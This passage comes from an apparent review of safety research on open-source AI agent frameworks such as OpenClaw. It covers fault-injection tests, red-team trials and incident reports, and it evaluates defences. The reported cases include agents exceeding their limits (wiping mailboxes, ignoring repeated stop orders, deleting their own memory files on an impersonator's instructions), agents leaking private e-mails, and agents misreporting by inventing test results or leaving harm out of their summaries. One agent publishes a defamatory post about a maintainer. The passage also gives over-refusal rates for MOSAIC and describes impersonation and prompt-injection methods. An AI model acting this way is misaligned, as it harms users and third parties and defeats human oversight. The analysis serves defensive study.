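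The two scenarios with protected files are the most open to dispute. If a user asks for a value from a file and the machine lets the agent act as administrator, using that power may seem to be what the user wanted. The taxonomy nevertheless rates a successful use as high severity. Without these two scenarios, the overall rate in the four main scaffolds falls from 65% to about 60%, so the main finding doesn't depend on them. One of the published results is also partly an artifact of the test, because GPT-5.4 recovered a protected value from the computer's environment settings, where the researchers' setup command had left it. But while looking there, it also displayed an OpenAI API key unrelated to the request.

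Model-assigned labels are a larger source of uncertainty. In a check of 260 behaviours, experts agreed with GPT-5.4 mini on 96.5% of the categories and 89.2% of the severities. This shows that the model applied the definitions much as the experts did, but not that the definitions are right, and the researchers had completely rewritten the severity rules after an earlier check. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 150 of the runs labelled as meltdowns, it gave 82% of them the same label. Applying that share to all 1,297 would lower the headline figure to about 53%. This is only a rough indication of how much the choice of grader matters, because Gemini might also label runs as meltdowns that GPT-5.4 mini had cleared.

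Some labels also penalise effort that a user might welcome. A person whose data file has moved may be glad if the agent searches an archive for it, but the taxonomy can count such a broad search as a medium-severity behaviour. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test with twelve kinds of tool fault, is even stricter in some cases. An agent that is denied a permission passes only if it reports the failure and tries no workaround. That standard is reasonable for a permission, which somebody may have withheld on purpose, but less so for a broken link, which is usually an accident.

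Finally, the scenarios were designed to obstruct the agent, and all 2,000 runs contained an error. They therefore don't show how often such errors occur naturally, a limit that *AgentFaultBench* (2026), another test that injects faults, also states for its own categories. Nobody has measured that frequency for installed agents. If, for illustration, one task in 50 met an error of this kind, a 65% rate would mean a meltdown in 1.3% of tasks, or about two every three days for an agent that handles 50 tasks a day. Jha and colleagues call their findings a lower bound, which is fair for the kinds of behaviour that can occur but not for the rate in daily use.

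### In what sense the behaviour is emergent

Meltdowns are emergent in the modest sense that they arise from the combination of a model, a scaffold and an obstacle. The request is harmless, the error contains no instructions, and the same agents do almost nothing unsafe when the task goes smoothly. The outcome depends on both the model and the scaffold. GPT-5, for example, behaves differently in Claw Code and HAL. Meltdowns are still partly predictable, since knowing the type of error is enough to make a fair guess at the risk.

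In the published runs, the agents were still pursuing the user's task when they overstepped, so their behaviour does not imply a hidden motive. Anthropic also attributes real break-ins during its cybersecurity tests to Claude mistaking the targets for part of the exercise. Jha and colleagues suggest that developers have optimised agents to finish tasks without teaching them how to stop when they are stuck. This would explain why persistent-goal mode increases the number of unsafe actions, but it remains a conjecture because the researchers did not test the models' training or internal activity.

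The unreported behaviours are harder to interpret. An agent that leaves a break-in out of its final answer may be concealing it, or may just be summarising a long run, which means omitting harmless steps too. Experimenters could compare how often agents omit harmful and harmless steps of similar importance, or ask them afterwards for a full list of what they did. Careless summarising would be the more likely explanation if agents then listed everything, but continuing to leave out the harmful steps in particular would be much stronger evidence of concealment.

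## Live trials and incident reports

Live trials and incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the task, error or attack the agent will face. In a live trial, most of that depends on the people who use the agent, and an incident report usually comes from someone who wasn't testing anything. Records of live trials and incidents contain less detail than records of experiments, though, and it is often hard to tell whether the model, the scaffold or a person caused the failure.

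### Two weeks with six OpenClaw agents

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had e-mail accounts, memory files and access to a Discord server, where they talked to their owners, other researchers and each other. They could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and had no restrictions on their tools. The researchers who attacked the agents wanted to find out which failures were possible, which a single example of each can show. They did not try to measure how often each failure would occur.

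One researcher, who was not Ash's owner, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed on a public Discord channel that there was a secret, so she asked it to delete the e-mail containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting mail. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting its whole local mail account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash wiped its mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the e-mail still in the mailbox on the mail company's website, and he had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

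The model made several bad judgements here. It didn't suggest changing the password, asked the wrong person for confirmation, and claimed a result it hadn't checked. OpenClaw let a guest's request lead to the loss of the owner's mail client without involving the owner. The researchers had given Ash unlimited access to the command line but no way to delete a single message, which made a drastic solution more likely. A person with no authority over the account also approved the reset twice, so Ash did not act on its own initiative.

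Other tests examined whether agents obey people who don't own them. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who gave no reason for the requests. Another researcher complained to Ash about lost e-mails, rejected its suggestions, accused it of violating privacy and claimed time was running out. Ash apologised and sent him a list of 124 e-mails with their senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it sent the text of nine e-mails that had nothing to do with him.

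Both base models complied with strangers' requests, so the problem isn't limited to one of them. OpenClaw's prompt names the owner, but in this set-up OpenClaw didn't give other people narrower permissions, so the model had to work out who was entitled to what. The researchers had also put agents with full access in a shared chat, contrary to OpenClaw's guidance about having a single trusted operator. An assistant in a laboratory might reasonably list files for a colleague, but handing over other people's mail is much harder to defend.

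In the most damaging case, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for private information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious and refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. This failed in the same channel because Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID had not changed. It worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the display name as proof of identity. The researcher then instructed Ash to prepare to shut down, delete the files containing its memory, personality and tool settings, change its name and reassign administrative access, and Ash complied.

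Kimi K2.5 accepted a name that anyone can copy, although it had checked the user ID in the other channel. OpenClaw treated the private channel as a fresh session, so the result of the earlier check did not carry over. OpenClaw also allowed the agent to delete its own instruction files. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions, which would have let Ash compare the sender's ID with it. The attack also required a private channel open to the impostor. OpenClaw's pairing codes can keep strangers out, but someone the owner has already let in could still try the same trick.

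### Attacks that failed

The agents also withstood many attacks. In one series of tests, an agent refused to spread a fake system update that contained encoded instructions, did not follow commands hidden in an image, and dismissed more than 14 variations of invented administrator tags. An agent also declined to forge the sender of an e-mail, even after the researcher explained that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis was less consistent. It refused to give a stranger its owner's social security number, but disclosed that number and a bank account number when the stranger asked for the text of the e-mails. It then refused his request to change the account number in the stored mail, although it was technically able to do so.

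The agents Doug and Mira both rejected an e-mail from someone who claimed to be their real owner and alleged that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to be suspicious, but they checked the story by asking the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly stolen, and a real thief could have reassured them just as easily. In another exchange, Doug saw that a researcher had asked both agents for the same file operations. Mira had complied, and Doug warned it without having been told to share such information. Mira said it would stop.

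Most of the failed attacks were easy to recognise because they used encoded text, false authority or an open request for forgery. The successful ones often looked like ordinary office requests, sometimes with emotional pressure added. This difference may reflect what the models' providers trained them to recognise, but the trial is too small to establish that. The researchers did not document every failed attempt, and several had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the paper.

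Shapira and colleagues distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering would probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different kind of system. Engineers can give an agent a private workspace, but an agent that doesn't understand who can see what it writes may still leak information. They consider both prompt injection and the private-channel impersonation fundamental.

That last classification is debatable. Discord supplied a user ID that the impostor could not copy, and ordinary code could have compared it with the owner's before the model read the message. The "constitution" case is a better example of a fundamental problem. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the Discord server and to save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could edit the online document containing the rules, and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in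 particular ways. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Checking the sender's identity would not have caught this, because Ash fetched the text itself from a source it had already accepted.

### Incidents reported by owners and victims

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook "and other platforms", according to The Straits Times' *When machines do the flirting*, a report from the news agency AFP. He found that the agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and had begun screening candidates. Luo said he was looking for love but that the profile did not represent him authentically.

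AFP quotes the profile, so its existence is reasonably well documented. Luo is the only source for what instructions he gave and for the claim that he gave no more specific ones. A dating site for agents could also count as one of the "other platforms", in which case the agent interpreted a vague instruction more broadly than he intended. A professor interviewed by AFP said that the site allows agents only to swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, either the site generated the profile when the agent signed up or a person helped create it.

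He made this remark about another profile on the site, which used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model, without her consent. He thought a person had probably connected an agent to a fake account containing her pictures. The profile clearly harmed her, but it is poor evidence of an agent acting on its own.

Summer Yue's case has better evidence of what the agent did. Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, posted in February 2026 that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox. She had instructed it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, in wording that Willison reproduces. A screenshot shows the agent running mail commands, one of them under a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing and then told it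 three times to stop, but the commands continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

The screenshot shows the commands and the ignored messages, but the original instruction and the extent of the loss come from Yue's own account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails, citing her posts. Nothing indicates that anyone directed the deletion, and Yue had little to gain from inventing a story that embarrassed her. She called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*.

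Yue blames compaction, in which a scaffold shortens a long conversation by replacing older parts with a summary. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, but it can't explain why the agent ignored the messages she sent afterwards. Her orders to stop may have been waiting in OpenClaw's queue until the agent finished its turn. Her settings also evidently let the agent run mail commands without approval, so her instruction in the chat was the only safeguard.

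### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The incident with the fullest public record harmed someone who had nothing to do with the agent. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and he closed it because matplotlib requires a person who understands each new piece of code. The account responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words under the name MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, used personal information from the internet and presented invented details as facts. The account later apologised.

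All of these exchanges were public. Willison (2026) concluded from the account's profile and behaviour that it ran on OpenClaw, which its operator later confirmed. Shambaugh analysed GitHub's records and found that the account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept this up alone, but the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any point, so the records don't rule out human direction.

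The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so the post can't be tied to any one of them. His statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, describes very little supervision. When the agent told him about a comment on its work, he usually told it to respond without asking him. He denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. (One sentence of the denial lacks a "not", presumably by mistake.)

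The operator also published the agent's personality file, which calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to stand down and to champion free speech. The file does not tell the agent to attack anyone, and it tells the agent not to leak private information. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to revise it, and the operator said he did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The agent may have written some of those lines and then followed them, or the operator may have written them himself and preferred not to admit it.

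Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. He cites the speed of the research and writing, the style of the text and the lack of further attacks as evidence that the agent acted alone. However, the operator is anonymous and unverifiable, and the personality file could be a fabrication. Shambaugh was the target and the estimates are his alone, but he lists the evidence for each possibility. The virtual machine kept the operator's own data safe throughout but did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent was free to publish.

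A later accusation is harder to assess. In late November 2026, Jake Kozloski, head of the dating company Keeper, posted that Claude had rewritten the company's matchmaking code against his engineers' instructions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* that the new code treated skin tone as a protected field. If a member asked for light skin and blue eyes, the code discarded both. Keeper estimated that this affected about 6.5% of members with written preferences about looks.

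The test Kozloski shared shows what the code does but can't establish what the engineers had asked for. Another AI model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, conducted the audit that blamed Claude. Anthropic attributes the change to excessive caution and denies sabotage. If the engineers did give contrary instructions, Claude's training overrode them. The incident is weak evidence about open-source scaffolds because the report does not identify the software in which Claude was running.

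### Damage to files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approvals.) Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and the US vulnerability database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused any known harm.

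Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Zhong and colleagues say that the agent lied in another 11%, for example by inventing test results, but a false statement in a log can't prove that the agent intended to deceive.

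They then sorted all 290 reports by cause. A report can have several causes, so the counts below overlap.

| What went wrong | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model pursued the wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files that the user wanted to rename |
| Model went beyond the task | 50 | Deleted all project code instead of only the files it had created |
| Model misused a tool | 27 | Tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder |
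| Model ignored an instruction | 38 | Skipped the step of checking the user's rules |
| Instruction dropped out of the prompt | 28 | Compaction removed it during a long session |
| Model followed a planted instruction | 21 | Leaked secrets after reading a web page |
| Shell command got round a rule for other tools | 77 | Read a forbidden file with an ordinary system command |
| Command filter missed the real effect | 52 | Blocked one way of deleting files but not another |
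| Sandbox did not fit the work | 41 | Blocked a project's tests, or left important files exposed |

The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports and the scaffold in 218, so at least 96 reports must involve both (168 + 218 − 290). Typically, the model chooses a harmful command and the scaffold's filter lets it through. Deciding which of the two is at fault also takes judgement. Zhong and colleagues attribute dropped instructions to the model, although the scaffold does the shortening that drops them, and they acknowledge that a better model alone could not solve this. If Yue's explanation for her lost e-mails is right, her case belongs in the same group.

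Prompt injection accounts for only 21 reports, which fits the experiments in which agents did harm after ordinary errors, without an attacker. Its true share may be higher, because people usually notice a lost folder but may not notice leaked passwords. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases that the affected user never noticed.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels. They often had only the user's description of what happened. That is usually enough to establish that a file disappeared, but it is less reliable evidence of whether the model misunderstood the request or the user worded it badly.

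### From single cases to rates and causes

A well-documented incident shows that a failure can happen with a particular combination of model, scaffold and settings. Estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many times it could have happened but didn't. Zhong and colleagues note that coding agents have millions of users. With that many users, 158 confirmed incidents in about two years could mean that serious damage is rare, or that few people report it. Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 reports and Copilot in 28, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have more users who let it work unattended, or users more inclined to complain publicly.

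Publicity also distorts the record of incidents. According to Fortune (2026), Yue was the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, largely because her job is to make AI safe. Someone in a different job could have lost the same e-mails without any press coverage. The articles about her also draw on the same few posts, so they don't independently confirm what happened.

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, differs from Yue's own account of the case. Its summary, which is marked as AI-generated, describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule that Yue had set. According to Yue, the rule was no longer in the agent's prompt. A more obedient model might help prevent a repeat if the agent ignored the rule, but it could not follow a rule that was missing from its prompt.

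Even people who are watching closely can misjudge the cause of an agent's behavior. During the trial by Shapira and colleagues, some agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange of messages, and their alarmed owner took one offline. It later emerged that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. The researchers then deliberately created a loop by telling Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, and it lasted at least nine days. In another case, Quinn's answers about the jailing of a Hong Kong publisher kept breaking off with an "unknown error". The researchers attribute this to the Chinese provider's API, but an owner might easily have blamed OpenClaw.

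Finding the cause usually means repeating the event with one part changed. This would be fairly simple for Yue's incident. Someone could fill a test inbox until compaction occurs, then compare an instruction given in the chat with the same instruction in a file that the scaffold adds to every prompt. A separate run could test whether an order to stop reaches the model while it is working. The matplotlib attack would be much harder to reproduce, because that would require the operator's messages, the earlier versions of the personality file and the name of the model running that night.

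## Tests of repairs: secure defaults, permission checks and isolation

A repair can act where strangers connect to an agent, where the model proposes an action, or where a command reaches the computer. Most published experiments test repairs that act on proposed actions. They usually report how many attacks a repair stopped, but fewer measure whether the agent could still do its job.

### Safer settings at installation

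The simplest repairs change the defaults for settings that most owners never open. The new defaults limit the gateway to local connections, require a login and turn on the sandbox. The connection limit and the login work equally well whichever model the agent uses.

According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, the OpenClaw 2.0 installer stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, before it changes anything. This is better than a warning, which a hurried user can skip. It doesn't protect users who keep running an old version, and the sandbox is still off by default.

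The effect on the number of exposed servers is unknown. A scanning company could measure it by repeating an earlier search unchanged and comparing versions.

An agent that listens only for local connections still needs a login, because a malicious web page can reach it through the owner's browser, as Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*. Sandboxes can also have unsafe defaults. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25421 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes a container in which OpenClaw started the Chromium browser with its built-in sandbox disabled, leaving one barrier fewer for an attacker who took control of the part of the browser that displays pages. Until the maintainers removed this setting, owners who had switched on the container sandbox had less protection than the name implied.

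Network settings do nothing about a hostile e-mail, because the owner opened that channel on purpose.

### Rules for each tool call

A defence against an attack that arrives by e-mail has to act after the model has read the message. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a program between the agent and its tools. The program compares every tool call with a list of rules, each of which names a tool and can restrict its arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows, and no language model takes part in that decision.

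In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an e-mail titled "TODOs for the week" requires.

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first list. It allows only a search for an e-mail with that sender and subject.
2. The e-mail asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The model proposes three more permissions: reading mail, looking up the user's Slack details and posting to Slack. Someone has to approve this longer list.
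3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice. The model narrows the Slack permission to messages addressed to alice, which needs no approval.
4. One of the 20 recent e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent obeys and calls the tool for sending mail. No rule allows that tool, so the program blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.
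5. The agent posts the summary.

Progent distinguishes step 2 from step 3 with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement always holds. A new list takes effect automatically only if the solver proves that the new list allows no calls that the old one didn't. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker fools the model that writes the rules.

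On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed the users' own tasks about as often as before. Results were similar when the researchers added Progent to agents built with LangChain and with OpenAI's developer kit.

These low rates are reassuring about careless users, because Shi and colleagues imitated one by automatically approving every request for more permissions. The rates therefore reflect how well a language model wrote the rules, rather than the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first list of permissions and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed approval. However, the attacks are old, and many recent models resist them unaided. Claude Sonnet 4 let through 6.8% of attacks without Progent and 0.5%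 with it.

Rules of this kind cannot settle every decision. In the example, the Slack rule fixes the recipient but allows any text, so a hostile e-mail could still put a false statement into the summary. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. A rule also cannot establish whether the user would want everything requested in the "TODOs" e-mail, which the approver has to decide in step 2.

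*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes two further criticisms of such rules: people make mistakes when writing them, and updates based on hostile text may loosen them. The solver prevents this loosening only if the approver rejects bad requests.

Progent checks tool calls, so it does little to protect against insecure software. For example, a malicious plugin that runs inside OpenClaw's gateway makes no tool call for Progent to check. The version of Progent that requires no changes to the agent's code also misses built-in tools that bypass MCP.

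Per-call rules should also help when an agent exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved. Summer Yue had asked her agent only to suggest deletions, so under such rules it would have had no permission to delete mail. Shi and colleagues tested the rules only against attacks, so this is still a prediction.

### Asking a person first

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested OpenClaw with six models on 47 attack scenarios, first without and then with an approval layer. The layer lets through commands known to be safe, such as listing files. It checks other commands for risky patterns, disguised code and attempts to work outside the sandbox, then rates their risk. In the strict setting used for the test, a command rated medium risk or above needs a person's approval and fails if nobody answers.

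| Model in OpenClaw | Blocked without the layer (%) | Blocked with the layer (%) | Attacks the model let through | Of these, stopped by the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0 | 91.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1 | 72.3 | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9 | 65.9 | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7 | 31.9 | 34 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4 | 25.5 | 36 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 39 | 1 |

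The layer stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that got past the models, or 12%. It helped least with the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, where it caught one attack in 39. Replacing DeepSeek with Opus would have gained 66 percentage points, while the largest gain from the layer was 17. The paper reports no repeated runs, so a gain of one or two scenarios could be due to chance.

Shan and colleagues are most concerned about attempts to read files outside the agent's working folder. OpenClaw blocked three of 18 such attempts (17%), across three scenarios and six models. The "sandbox" in these scenarios was just a folder the agent was supposed to stay in, and without the layer nothing stopped a command from reaching files outside it. One scenario involved reading a system file that any program can normally read. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a real container would confine an agent,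 and the researchers recommend using one.

They ran no honest tasks to measure usefulness. A layer that paused every command would have had a perfect score.

No real approvers took part either. Shan and colleagues leave that to future work, so their figures don't measure how a tired or busy person would respond. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read a plan more carefully than a single command.

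Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their overall refusal rate was 13.6%. If people like them had decided whether to approve the eight attacks that the approval layer caught with GPT-5.3 Codex, they would have stopped about one. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and may have taken less care than an owner would.

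By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check (auto mode) blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers caught only six that it had allowed. Adding a person after the automated check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

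The automated check may also reduce unrequested harm. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. One case inside the company closely resembles the meltdowns that Jha and colleagues provoked. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

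Trajectory Labs' failure to get a prompt injection past auto mode is weaker evidence for the permission check than it seems, because attacks rarely succeeded even without it. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against the three Claude models was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, and OpenAI's equivalent check for Codex reduced their success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%.

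Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. These customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to running systems themselves.

### A safety step inside the loop

An agent can also check its own plan before acting. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes one such method, MOSAIC. The model writes a plan, can then assess risks such as permission changes, sensitive data and irreversible effects, and either calls a tool or calls a special refusal tool that ends the run. Small open models were also trained to decide when to use these steps. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received only the scaffold, which any framework maintainer could add without access to the model's weights.

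| Result | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o with MOSAIC | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 with MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks (lower is safer) | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0% | 19% | 0% | 24% |
| Successful injections in the user's prompt | 76% | 21% | 42% | 26% |
| Successful injections in material the agent reads | 67% | 27% | 3% | 2% |

The paper claims that these gains did not reduce usefulness, citing the harmless tasks that the two models completed on Agent Security Bench. But on AgentHarm, the models refused about a fifth to a quarter of the harmless tasks, having refused none before. These tasks are hard cases because each is the harmless counterpart of a harmful one, though an owner would still notice an assistant that refused one in five of them.

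GPT-5 gained little from MOSAIC against instructions hidden in material it read, since only 3% of those attacks worked without MOSAIC. With it, the model refused in 65% of those runs. A refusal ends the run, so the user's task presumably went unfinished in many of them. This gives an attacker an easy way to stop the agent from working.

In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models, the separate safety assessment increased refusals of harmful tasks beyond what the refusal tool achieved without it. The model refused 87% of these tasks with both additions and 59% with the refusal tool but no separate assessment. The training had mixed effects on Phi-4, another small model. It refused far fewer harmless tasks (19% instead of 43%), but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

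MOSAIC relies on the model's judgement, so it can't repair an unprotected gateway or stop a plugin that runs without the model. Assessing irreversible effects might well help an agent that hits an ordinary error, such as a missing file or a blocked website, but the experiments did not include such errors.

### Add-on protection for OpenClaw

An owner who doesn't want to wait for the maintainers can install a security add-on. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds. A skill adds safety rules to the prompt. A plugin makes the gateway listen only on the local machine, checks for missing logins and exposed passwords, and raises an alarm if someone alters the agent's configuration or instruction files. The third, the Watcher, is a separate copy of OpenClaw that follows the first agent's session and can make it pause and ask the user to confirm an action.

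An attacker who controls the working agent can tell it to uninstall a safety skill, but the same instruction would not remove the Watcher, because it runs outside that agent. The Watcher still has to read much of what the working agent reads, so hostile text might mislead it as well.

To evaluate ClawKeeper, the researchers wrote 140 test cases, 20 in each of seven categories, including prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious skills. Two people judged each result. ClawKeeper stopped 85–90% of the attacks in each category, and 123 of the 140 overall. Seven existing add-ons stopped 45–70% of the attacks in the categories they support, and none supports more than three categories.

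Liu and colleagues built both ClawKeeper and the test, so the tool probably covers what the test contains. The results also don't include OpenClaw without an add-on. Its model, GLM-5, may have refused some of the attacks by itself, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from ClawKeeper. The main results also don't show how much each of ClawKeeper's three parts contributed. In another test, the Watcher's success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it processed 100 new cases, but these came from the same seven categories.

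The judges were supposed to count a defence as successful only if it left legitimate functions intact, but there is no separate score for legitimate tasks, so it is unclear how much the defences reduce usefulness. Running a Watcher on the owner's machine takes about as much computing power as running a second OpenClaw. A Watcher in the cloud avoids this load but receives the contents of the owner's sessions. Either way, the owner has to open and secure a port for the Watcher.

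Unusually, ClawKeeper covers both insecure settings and hostile input, but few of its tests concern an agent that causes harm without an attacker. The closest is a request to summarise notes that happen to contain a password, which the agent should leave out.

### Containers

A container gives a program its own view of the computer's files and network. The owner decides which folders appear inside it and which outside services the program can reach. If an agent running in the container tries to delete the home folder, it can delete only files in the container and in any folders the owner has shared with write access.

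A container limits the damage a command can do, whether the agent ran it because of a software flaw, a planted instruction or a mistake by the model, provided that the container has no vulnerability.

OpenClaw offers containers as an option, while NanoClaw, an alternative that VentureBeat presented as ready for business use in August 2026, builds its agents around them. VentureBeat judged that NanoClaw has a smaller attack surface (fewer places where an attacker could get in) than OpenClaw 2.0. Confirming this opinion about its design would require an attack test of both systems on the same tasks and model.

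A container could have prevented the incident in which an agent deleted a user's home folder while trying to remove a file named "~". It would not have saved Yue's e-mails, because they were on a mail company's server and her agent had working access to them. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh ran on an isolated machine throughout, which did not prevent the attack.

Isolation also makes an assistant less useful. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* recommends running OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox without access to sensitive data. An assistant confined this way can't sort its owner's mail, which is one of the main reasons to install it. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

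Sharing one mailbox and one folder is a sensible compromise, although working access to a mailbox means the agent again meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, even inside a container. To measure the drawbacks of isolation, researchers could give an agent the same legitimate tasks inside and outside a container and count how many it completes and how many extra permissions the owner has to grant.

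### Who can make the repairs

| Repair | Insecure software | Hostile input | Harm without an attacker | Usefulness measured | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults | Yes | Only through the sandbox | Only through the sandbox | No | Maintainers |
| Rules for each tool call | No | Tested | Plausible, not tested | Yes | Maintainers, installers |
| Human approval | No | Tested without real approvers | Little evidence | No | Maintainers, installers |
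| Automated review | No | Tested | Some evidence | Partly | Providers, maintainers |
| Safety step in the loop | No | Tested | Not tested | Yes | Maintainers, providers |
| ClawKeeper | Partly | Tested by its developers | Barely tested | No | Installers |
| Containers | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | No | Maintainers, installers |

Framework maintainers' choices affect the most users, because they apply to everyone who keeps the default settings. OpenClaw already has a mode that sends unlisted commands to a reviewer. Its maintainers could make this mode the default, though that might slow the agent down and increase the owner's bill.

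Anthropic made a similar change to its own scaffold. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting, and the company stopped charging those users for the check. But auto mode is part of Claude Code, so a person who connects OpenClaw to Claude through the API does not get it.

Model providers can train models to resist planted instructions and to stop when they are stuck, and this training affects every scaffold that uses the model. But installers, unlike providers, can close a port on the server where the scaffold runs, and they also choose the model and the accounts it can use. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, the choice of model made more difference than the approval layer. Many of the people now installing OpenClaw can't judge such results, so maintainers have good reason to choose safe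 settings for them.

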